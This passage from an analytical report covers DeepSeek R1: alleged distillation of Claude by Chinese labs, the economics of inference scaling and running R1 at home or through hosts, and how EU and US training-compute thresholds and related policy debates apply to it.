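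Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, but 150 times as many as *s1* needed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. That could be more useful than copying answers, because the lack of a reliable way to check work such as essays had limited R1's training.

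In September, Anthropic reported five more campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges. It attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that Alibaba's campaign targeted the chain-of-thought reasoning of two Claude models. It also described a different way of collecting examples, in which companies fed Claude users' conversations with the companies' own models.

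The companies responded with technical defences. Anthropic built systems to detect coordinated use of many accounts and requests for chains of thought, tightened its checks on educational and research accounts, and began work on making Claude's answers less useful as training data. The September advisory recommended similar steps, including subtle changes to the answers sent to suspected distillers. Such changes could harm legitimate customers whom a company mistakes for distillers.

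The White House had entered the dispute in April, when the Kratsios memo accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* lists the White House's plans to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold foreign groups accountable. Lawfare's writers doubted that this would worry China's AI companies much.

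The day after the September advisory, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and says that AI companies routinely use it on their own models, but it objects to competitors using false accounts and breaking its terms.

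The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure its contribution to China's AI industry. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model in July, outside researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Request logs can show that a company copied, but measuring how much the copying helped would require training the same model without the copied data.

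Distillers may also switch to another company's models when one company strengthens its defences. In late October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

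## Running the model with more computing power

Anyone who downloads R1 or one of its distilled versions still needs computing power to run it. Kidd and Leicht both expected this to keep most people from using the strongest abilities, because the best results would take so much computation on each question. With R1, outsiders could check how much performance improves with extra inference compute and what that compute costs.

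### What longer reasoning achieved

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, including olympiads and the exams that select olympiad teams. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model solved 61.8% of them on a single attempt and generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens, about a twelfth as many. R1 did better in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics.

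R1 reasoned longer about harder problems. It wrote fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. These lengths emerged from training that rewarded correct answers, without DeepSeek setting them. DeepSeek admitted that R1 still sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions.

These figures don't show how much another thousand tokens would help on a given problem, because R1 wrote the most on the problems it was most likely to get wrong. R1 also differed from GPT-4o in two ways, since it wrote more and had been trained to reason. To separate these effects, DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 16 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer. GPT-4o, which lacked the reasoning training, barely improved, even though 16 attempts used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used.

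R1's training data may have included some of the 2024 AIME problems. The 2025 AIME came out too late to be included, and R1 solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 problems, compared with 12 for o1 and 2 for GPT-4o.

### Voting over 64 answers

R1 has no setting for how much it reasons. People who have the weights can make its reasoning longer by adding "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, but the simplest way to use more computing power is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek did this with 64 answers per problem on AIME 2024.

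| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

The exam has 30 problems, so voting took R1 from about 24 correct answers to 26, and GPT-4o from about three to four.

Taking the most common answer from many attempts helps only on problems where the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong attempts are scattered over many numbers, none of which appears more than 10% of the time. Out of 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 19 votes and no wrong answer gets more than about six. The vote almost always succeeds, although a single attempt usually fails. If the right answer instead appears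 5% of the time and one tempting mistake appears 20% of the time, the mistake wins by about 13 votes to three, and the model does worse than it would with one attempt.

There were few such problems on AIME for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's explanation is that the attempts don't build on one another, and a model that rarely goes back to correct itself keeps producing first guesses. R1 does much of its checking within a single attempt.

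R1 gained only seven points because there was little left to gain. It solved 27 of the 30 problems (90%) at least once in 64 attempts. Voting already gave the right answer to 26 of those, so a perfect method of choosing among the 64 answers would have added only one more.

The distilled models had more room to improve. With 64 votes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3%, above R1's score on a single attempt. If its answers are about as long as R1's, the 64 attempts take roughly 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1. But the small model's weights take up only about 7 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so someone with a good gaming computer could run it and, given enough time, match R1's single-attempt performance in competition mathematics.

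That result doesn't apply to every kind of work. AIME answers are whole numbers, so votes are easy to count, but sixty-four essays or laboratory procedures will all differ, and someone has to work out which is best.

### The price of one problem

At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. A competition problem is only about 120 tokens long, so nearly all of the cost is in the output. For R1's average chain of thought, it comes to:

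8,793 × $2.19 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.019

In March 2025, OpenAI also began selling developers o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation on each question, for $600 per million output tokens (Crouse 2025, *Have Some Spare Cash*). The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's models use as many tokens as R1.

| Model | One answer | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | $0.019 | $1.23 |
| o1 | $0.53 | $34 |
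| o1-pro | $5.28 | $338 |

On these assumptions, 64 answers from R1 cost less than a quarter as much as one from o1-pro. For the whole AIME exam, single answers from R1 would cost about 58 cents, and voting among 64 answers to each question would cost about $37. Voting adds roughly two correct answers, at about $18 each. This is much more per correct answer than R1 costs without voting, but most people could afford it.

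The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, accepted that R1 was about 30 times cheaper than o1 per token. He put the real advantage closer to tenfold for people who only want the final answer, because DeepSeek charges for the chain of thought. But OpenAI charges for o1's hidden reasoning too, so the adjustment isn't needed. Mowshowitz also quoted a researcher who had run R1 and o1-preview on PlanBench, a test of planning. R1 got similar results for 1/21 of the cost.

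However, R1's users ran out of useful ways to spend money long before they reached o3's budget. The $3,000 that o3 used on a single ARC-AGI puzzle would pay for about 156,000 R1 answers of average length. There was no known way to combine that many answers into a result like o3's, and on AIME the gains from combining answers had nearly run out by 64 answers.

### Memory, arithmetic and the number of users

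The prices above are for using DeepSeek's service. Running the full model privately is harder, mainly because it needs so much memory. At one byte per parameter, its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes available on a standard server with eight H100 chips.

R1 needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a gate selects the sections of the network that process each token, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains. Only 37 billion parameters are used for each token, so R1 performs about 74 billion operations per token instead of the 1.3 trillion it would need if it used them all. The other parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need them.

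At that rate, an average competition answer takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an H800 running at its theoretical maximum speed could do in less than a second. In practice, the answer takes minutes because the model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the active weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

A company with many users can fetch some weights once and use them for several people's tokens. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that larger groups of requests produce more tokens per chip, which largely determines the cost of a token, but each user gets an answer more slowly. The German company Aleph Alpha points out in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) that a mixture of experts needs especially large groups. Different users' tokens go to different sections of the model, so at first each new request mostly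 requires fetching more weights. The full saving comes only when there are enough requests to use nearly all 671 billion parameters.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the company's figures for one day of running V3 and R1 together. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. At $2 per GPU-hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day, equivalent to running about 1,800 H800s. If the whole cost is assigned to the output, a million output tokens cost 52 cents to produce, about a quarter of R1's price.

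DeepSeek calculated that it would have taken in $562,027 that day if it had charged R1's prices for every token, and its *open infra index* advertises the result as a profit margin of 545% over cost. The revenue is theoretical because V3 was cheaper, and the cost covers only the chips. Still, the figures suggest that DeepSeek did not subsidize R1's low price.

Outsiders soon matched this efficiency. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* described a system running DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens and published the software. At that rate, 64 answers to a competition problem cost 11 cents. At $2 per chip per hour, all 96 chips would cost about $190 an hour and could generate roughly 110,000 answers of average length in that time. These estimates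 assume that the chips are always busy and that long answers don't slow them down, so real costs would be higher.

### Running R1 at home

A person with one question can't split the cost of running the model among many users, but can shrink the model. **Quantization** stores each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision. A week after R1's release, Unsloth (2025) published a version of the full model that took up 131 gigabytes instead of 720. Compressing every layer equally had made the model repeat itself endlessly or write gibberish. Unsloth instead kept some layers at about 4 bits per parameter, reduced most of the expert sections to about 1.5, and reported that the result still worked well.

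That version could run on a single $5,600 Mac Studio, according to snowkylin's guide to running the model at home, *a note on deepseek r1*. Mowshowitz quoted a developer who had run a less compressed version on two Apple M2 Ultra computers, faster than reading speed. The same developer told the owner of a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory that it would run the 32-billion-parameter distilled model without trouble.

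Home users had to wait longer instead of paying more. At 10 tokens per second, an average competition answer takes about 15 minutes, and 64 answers take more than 15 hours. A business could not serve customers that way, but someone with one important question could leave the computer running overnight.

### Renting R1 from other companies

Most people who wanted R1 without using DeepSeek's service didn't need their own hardware, because the MIT licence let any company host the model and sell access to it. Demand for such access appeared within days of the release. One user quoted by Mowshowitz wanted R1 for work but feared exposing confidential material to DeepSeek, and asked whether anyone offered it with a stronger privacy policy.

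Other hosts charged more than DeepSeek. Princeton's page on *DeepSeek R1 (January 2025)* uses a price of $7 per million output tokens for its tests. In January 2026, LLM Stats, a site that compares AI services, listed R1 at $7 from Together and $8 from Fireworks. The $7 price is more than three times DeepSeek's launch price and about an eighth of o1's. At that price, one competition answer costs 6 cents and 64 answers cost just under $4.

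These hosts' prices were also 35 to 40 times the cost that LMSYS had reported eight months earlier. The cost of serving a model can fall quickly without much benefit to its users. Better software lowers costs for a host whose chips are busy, but a year-old model may not attract enough requests to keep them busy. The host also has little reason to cut its price if customers are moving to newer models.

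Both hosts listed a limit of about 131,000 tokens, four times the 32,768 that DeepSeek allowed R1 in its own tests. At Together's price, a customer could fill that limit with reasoning for about 92 cents, though R1 had not been trained to use chains that long.

Cheap tokens also helped little on tasks that R1 did badly. Princeton tested it as an agent, a program that takes many steps and uses tools. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, R1 scored 30.3% and the run cost $73. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce published research, it scored 6.7% for $81. R1 did not offer the best accuracy for its cost on any of the nine benchmarks.

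### Ord's argument about open weights

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in February 2025 that if AI progress came to depend on inference compute, open weights would matter less. His Forethought essay is the fullest version of the argument that Leicht and Kidd made before R1 came out.

A company that improves a model by training it for longer pays for the training once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits. Longer reasoning can also improve a model, but whoever runs it has to pay for that reasoning on every question. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). To match a model with 100 times the pre-training, a user would need about 720 times as much inference compute for each answer. Ord concluded that open models could become less useful, less dangerous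 and less important strategically. Stealing a closed model's weights would also become less attractive, since the thief would still have to pay to run the model.

In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord described the new position of open-model users as "bring your own compute". He also said that someone with a lot of computing power might make already public weights far more capable, which would make proliferation worse. He was unsure how much this mattered, because anyone with that much computing power could perhaps train their own model.

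DeepSeek's own figures support the argument for a company that wants to offer R1 on the scale DeepSeek does. At the rate DeepSeek reported, running the service for a year would take about 16 million GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the final training runs for V3 and R1 combined. The company would save $5.9 million by downloading the weights, but would then spend about $32 million a year on chips.

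Someone who downloads the model can generate one answer to each of 100 difficult questions for about $2, or 64 answers to each for $123. Training a comparable model would cost millions of dollars.

Ord (2025) takes account of this difference in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the revised version of his February essay, published in October 2025 by the research organisation GovAI. He says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open weights, a qualifier missing from the corresponding claims in the February essay. He added that inference scaling could benefit someone who needs good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, because more models would be good enough for the purpose with enough computation on each question.

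In his February essay, Ord mentioned that someone could use enormous amounts of inference on a few important tasks, but only as a problem for training-compute thresholds. In October, he also applied the point to stolen and open weights, where it weakens his original conclusion. The later version is more convincing. In it, he also notes that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few tenfold increases, as R1's did on AIME, so someone with a few questions cannot make every open model dangerous.

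### Leicht's prediction

Leicht expected the cost of inference to limit misuse for a while. The table compares the costs for someone with little money and a few questions with those for a large business, using R1's launch price and the $3,000 it cost to run o3 on one ARC-AGI puzzle.

| Method | 100 questions in total | A million questions a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One R1 answer each | $1.93 | $7 million |
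| 64 R1 answers each | $123 | $450 million |
| o3 at its most expensive setting | $300,000 | $1.1 trillion |

Heavy inference is a serious expense for the business in every row, but for the person with 100 questions only in the last row.

Leicht's prediction failed for models at o1's level of ability 11 days after he made it. Anyone could get answers from R1 for a few cents, through DeepSeek or another host, or run a compressed version on a home computer. They did not have to go through one of the few companies that Leicht expected to screen dangerous requests. A host can still refuse customers, but DeepSeek does not control how many hosts there are or who runs the model privately.

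The prediction held for longer for the leading models, which were Leicht's subject. In January 2025 that meant o3. R1 was not as good, and Mowshowitz placed it slightly below o1 and further behind o1-pro. R1's users could not get o3's best results from it even with $300,000 to spend. They were limited by the model's quality rather than the price of inference, so they had to wait for a better open model.

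The delay before such a model appears therefore matters more for this kind of misuse than the cost of running it. That delay was short for the first reasoning models, with R1 released 130 days after o1-preview. Open models still trail the best closed ones in 2026. How much protection the delay gives depends on the task, since R1 nearly matched o1 on competition mathematics but was weak as an agent.

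Leicht was right that costs would fall and abilities would spread, and R1's quick arrival strengthens his warning against broad legal exemptions for open models. Kidd's similar argument about stolen models has the same weakness, because a thief with only a few questions would not face the huge bill for serving millions of people.

The cost of running open models has not fallen steadily, because the models have grown. DeepSeek's V4, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, so it is harder to fit on a home computer. Better software can make up for some of this growth. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how efficiently different chips ran the model after its release and reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. Such a large gain was probably possible only because the early software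 was so inefficient, so it is unlikely to recur every month. Ord warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that inference costs will eventually reach a floor and that nobody knows where it is.

Leicht also claimed that a free model is of little use to a country without large data centres, but R1 does not support this claim. DeepSeek's whole service ran on about 1,800 chips, and LMSYS reached similar efficiency with 96. Many countries could afford that many chips, provided they were able to buy or rent them. A country that wanted to run larger models as agents for much of its workforce would need far more, so Leicht's warning about depending on other countries' data centres is still reasonable for that kind of use.

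## Training-compute thresholds measured against R1

European and American governments based their first rules for advanced AI on the computation used to train a model, not to run it. DeepSeek published enough about V3 and R1 for outsiders to work out that R1 fell below every threshold meant to identify the most capable models. Some critics took this as evidence that such thresholds no longer work.

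### The thresholds and their purpose

Regulators can use a training-compute threshold as a first filter, leaving most models alone and concentrating on the few that used the most computation. A developer can estimate training compute with a few multiplications before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes expert time and can't be done until the model exists.

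The EU AI Act's main training-compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate training compute before the main pre-training run starts, and keep checking the total if the estimate is below the threshold.

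The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. California adopted the same threshold later that year in SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish safety information. Ord notes that the law's coverage also depends on a developer's revenue.

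### R1's position

At six operations per parameter per token, V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens put its pre-training at:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The compute used for reasoning training must be added to that. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so under its interpretation the compute for V3 and R1 is counted together. The compute R1-Zero used to generate answers during reinforcement learning also counts, because running a model as part of training is training compute.

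The reasoning work added about 5% to the GPU-hours. If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour as in pre-training, this added a little under 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They probably did less, since they spent much of that time generating text. The total is therefore at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US one.

This conclusion holds even if DeepSeek's figures are somewhat inaccurate. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the reported number, and more than five months on the same cluster instead of 54 days.

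Whether V3 crosses the EU threshold depends on its design. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training on the same text would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. Training a model that uses 405 billion parameters for every token, as Meta's Llama 3.1 does, would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

R1 still fell within the scope of the AI Act. The Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and R1 used about 35 times that much. Developers of such models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took no more than 10²⁵ FLOP, an open licence like R1's can exempt the developer from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

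### Distilled and modified models

The training compute for a distilled model includes both the distillation and the pre-training of its base model. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1/5,000 of the EU threshold. Its base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and Alibaba reports using up to 18 trillion tokens to pre-train that family of models. With 18 trillion tokens, the pre-training would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

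| Training covered | FLOP | Share of the EU line (10²⁵) | Share of the American line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of the 32-billion-parameter student alone | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| The same student, including Alibaba's pre-training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| R1, including V3's pre-training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| A model using 405 billion parameters per token, on V3's amount of text | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% | 36% |

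By this count, Alibaba and DeepSeek together used about as much computation to make the student as DeepSeek used to make R1. A training-compute threshold therefore doesn't separate the two models, even though the student fits on a laptop and R1 needs a large server.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. DeepSeek's distillation modified Qwen2.5-32B, another company's model. A third of that model's training computation is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 500 times what the distillation took.

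If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model like Qwen2.5-32B, that is a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the distillation still fell short of it by a factor of about 16. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high bar as deliberate, so that most fine-tuning creates no new duties.

The rule would also have missed R1 if another company had made it by downloading V3-Base and training it to reason. The extra training would have used about 5% of the original compute, far short of a third. The Commission chose a third because it expected that much extra training to change a model significantly. DeepSeek made a very significant change with less than a sixth of that amount, roughly doubling the score of V3's chat version on AIME.

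Nesov worried about a similar case, in which somebody adds reasoning to a model after its developer has released it. The one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could decide that a small amount of training was enough. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time and said that its approach might change.

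### The argument that R1 discredited thresholds

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a model with better data, better post-training or more computation when it answers, without adding much training compute. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Hooker therefore expected fixed thresholds to do a poor job of reducing risk.

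Six months later, R1 seemed to support this argument. Caparelli Piochi cited it as an example in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched o1's reported performance. Caparelli Piochi argued that training compute therefore no longer reliably predicted what a model could do once deployed, and attributed this to inference scaling.

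Inference scaling can't be the main reason R1 needed less training than o1, because both models reason at length before answering. More efficient training is a more likely reason, so the comparison with o1 is not good evidence for the inference-scaling explanation.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less training compute R1 needed than o1. Epoch AI cited a speculative estimate that R1 used a tenth of o1's compute, which would put o1 at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In that case, o1 was above the EU threshold, but both models were well below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. R1's falling below the American threshold would then be little evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency, because the threshold was too high to cover any of the first generation of reasoning models.

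V3 and R1 are a better pair for Caparelli Piochi's purpose because they have the same base model and nearly the same total training compute, but very different mathematics scores. Even with this pair, longer answers were only part of the change from V3 to R1, since DeepSeek first had to train the model to use them.

The best evidence for Hooker's case against compute thresholds comes from DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1 with about a tenth of the training compute. Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and V3 is below it, so anyone using the threshold to identify the more capable model would have picked the wrong one a month before R1 came out.

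Caparelli Piochi also argues that the problem gets worse when a reasoning model works as an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model and the total inference compute can far exceed the training compute. For R1, inference compute can exceed training compute across a whole service, but not in a single task. An average competition answer takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so 500 of them take about a ten-millionth of the training compute. At the output DeepSeek reported for one day, its entire service would take about nine months to use as much compute generating text as was used in training.

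A single user can't come close to matching R1's training budget but doesn't have to, because the important factor is how much each increase in inference compute improves the model's abilities.

### Ord's example and R1's plateau

In Ord's example, a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. By using 10,000 times more inference compute, it performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is ten times the US threshold.

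The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute in the example is uncertain. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference compute was equivalent to between 3 and 10 times more pre-training. Closing the example's 1,000-fold gap in training compute would take 1,000 times more inference compute at the high end of that range and almost 2 million times more at the low end. Ord's figure of 10,000 is a reasonable middle value, but small changes in the rate change it greatly.

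The example also requires the gains to continue through four tenfold increases, and R1's AIME results do not show that. Voting over 64 answers, which is less than two tenfold increases, raised R1's score by seven points. Voting over 10,000 answers, the full four increases, would have added little more.

This isn't a completely fair test of Ord's example, because R1 was already close to full marks and might have improved more on a harder exam. But GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve on the same exam, and voting barely helped it.

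One could also count R1's long chains of thought as part of the increase. R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens per competition problem as GPT-4o, and generating 64 such answers makes the total nearly 800 times as large. At the exchange rate between inference and training in Ord's example, that would equal about 150 times more training. R1 would then be equivalent to an ordinary chat model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold. But the calculation assumes that the exchange rate holds across that whole range, and R1's results give no reason to assume this except for problems with checkable answers.

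Ord allows for plateaus like R1's on AIME, but notes that AI companies are already working to overcome them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord thinks that deep research, an OpenAI product based on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold.

That makes the example more plausible for a leading company than for someone who downloaded R1. In January 2025, R1's weights did not come with a method for using 10,000 times more computation to produce a model of the next class. R1 is about as good as a model that probably took ten times more training, but Ord's example requires a factor of 1,000.

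### The replies

Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2024). They argued that training compute was the best available *initial* filter because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy and said that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to a notification and closer tests, and the tests should guide later decisions.

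On that view, any filter can miss a model, and one miss doesn't refute the use of compute thresholds. That is fair, but closer tests can correct the filter's mistake only when a harmless model crosses the threshold. If a harmful model falls below it, the tests are never run. If missing R1 was a mistake, it was of this second kind.

In the week after the market fell, Mowshowitz argued that R1 did not make thresholds pointless. DeepSeek had found cheaper ways to train and distil models, but the same methods would have given better results with more compute, and other companies could now use them with far more chips. If so, the most capable models would still be the ones trained with the most compute, and a high threshold would still cover them.

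Later results support the claim about scaling. Tang and colleagues' larger model did much better than their smaller one with the same kind of reasoning training. The leading companies kept spending more on computing, and their models have long since surpassed R1. Ord also accepts the claim. He thinks inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and worrying abilities, but he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models can use extra inference too.

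In January 2025, though, R1 was near the top, with only about a third of the training compute at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most advanced. Mowshowitz's argument explains why such a model would not stay there for long, but not how a regulator relying on compute would have noticed it in the meantime.

### Missing the frontier and missing a danger

Whether this was a serious failure depends on what the threshold is meant to identify. One aim is to identify the most capable current models, because they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has examined. The other is to identify every model above some fixed level of danger, such as the ability to give a beginner useful help with a biological weapon.

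The European Commission's guidelines state that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" should rise as models improve. By that definition, R1 was a strong candidate for extra scrutiny in early 2025 but is not one in late 2026, so a regulator who missed it would have overlooked a frontier model for a few months.

The danger posed by a given level of ability does not shrink as better models appear. If a model at R1's level could help someone build a weapon, it could still do so when a hundred better models existed, and by then more developers could afford to train one like it. R1's training compute alone can't show whether it was dangerous in this sense, but it does show that the compute needed for a given ability can fall below a fixed threshold soon after the first model with that ability appears.

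The two aims also require opposite changes to the threshold. A government has to raise it to keep identifying frontier models as the leading companies train larger ones, but lower it to keep identifying models with a fixed ability as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the slowest of the central estimates that Epoch AI collected, matching R1 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. If it falls tenfold each year, Epoch AI's own best guess, matching R1 would take 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the Commission's usual minimum for classifying a model as general-purpose.

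Pilz and colleagues' performance and access effects explain this. A compute threshold can identify frontier models as long as the biggest spenders build them, but no practical threshold could cover everyone who later matches their abilities without also covering thousands of harmless models. R1 is poor evidence against using thresholds to identify frontier models, because they missed it only briefly, but good evidence that they do not cover developers who catch up later.

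### What regulators had done by late 2026

The AI Act already had a way to deal with a model like R1. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

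The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold came after R1's time among the leading models, because the rules for general-purpose models began to apply only on August 2, 2025. No clear public record shows that the Commission had used this power on R1 or any other model by late 2026.

The procedure is also lopsided, because only companies above the line have to notify the Commission. A company that thinks its model is not among the most advanced can say so in that notification, and has an incentive to. If an advanced model falls below the line, the Commission or its panel has to spot it themselves, and with open weights they would probably do so after thousands of people had downloaded it.

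Europe's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, does address inference scaling. Ord notes that it requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess a model. This should make the tests more realistic, because a model that looks safe with little inference compute may not be safe with more. But the requirement applies only to the most advanced models, which are already above the training-compute threshold, so it would not have covered R1.

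The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the spring of 2026. The Commission can change it without a new law, and can add other benchmarks and indicators to keep up with more efficient algorithms and hardware. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that meant postponing the work beyond 2026. Giving the criteria lower priority was odd, because R1 had suggested that compute alone was not enough.

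Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. The experts and governments were worried that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, so it would soon stop distinguishing the leading models, and not that models like R1 would fall below it. Raising the threshold would fix the problem they were worried about, but it would leave future models like R1 further below it.

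The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed some rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That was more than 18 months after DeepSeek released R1.

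California had the clearest opportunity to respond to R1, because its legislature passed SB 53 about eight months after the release. The bill kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold from the rescinded federal order. Ord points out that SB 53, unlike the EU's Act, does not allow a switch to a test based on what models can do.

Kembery warned in 2024 that nobody had worked out what evidence or procedure governments would use to adjust their thresholds. The EU now has a procedure, and R1 provided some evidence, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not said what evidence would be enough for it to change its threshold.

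## Chip export controls after R1

Training-compute thresholds bind only companies within the jurisdiction of the government that sets them. DeepSeek was outside US jurisdiction, so American policy toward it relied on export controls, which bar companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. The first of these rules was just over two years old when R1 came out. Some commentators saw the model as proof that the controls had failed, while others saw it as a reason to tighten them.

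### How the controls are meant to work

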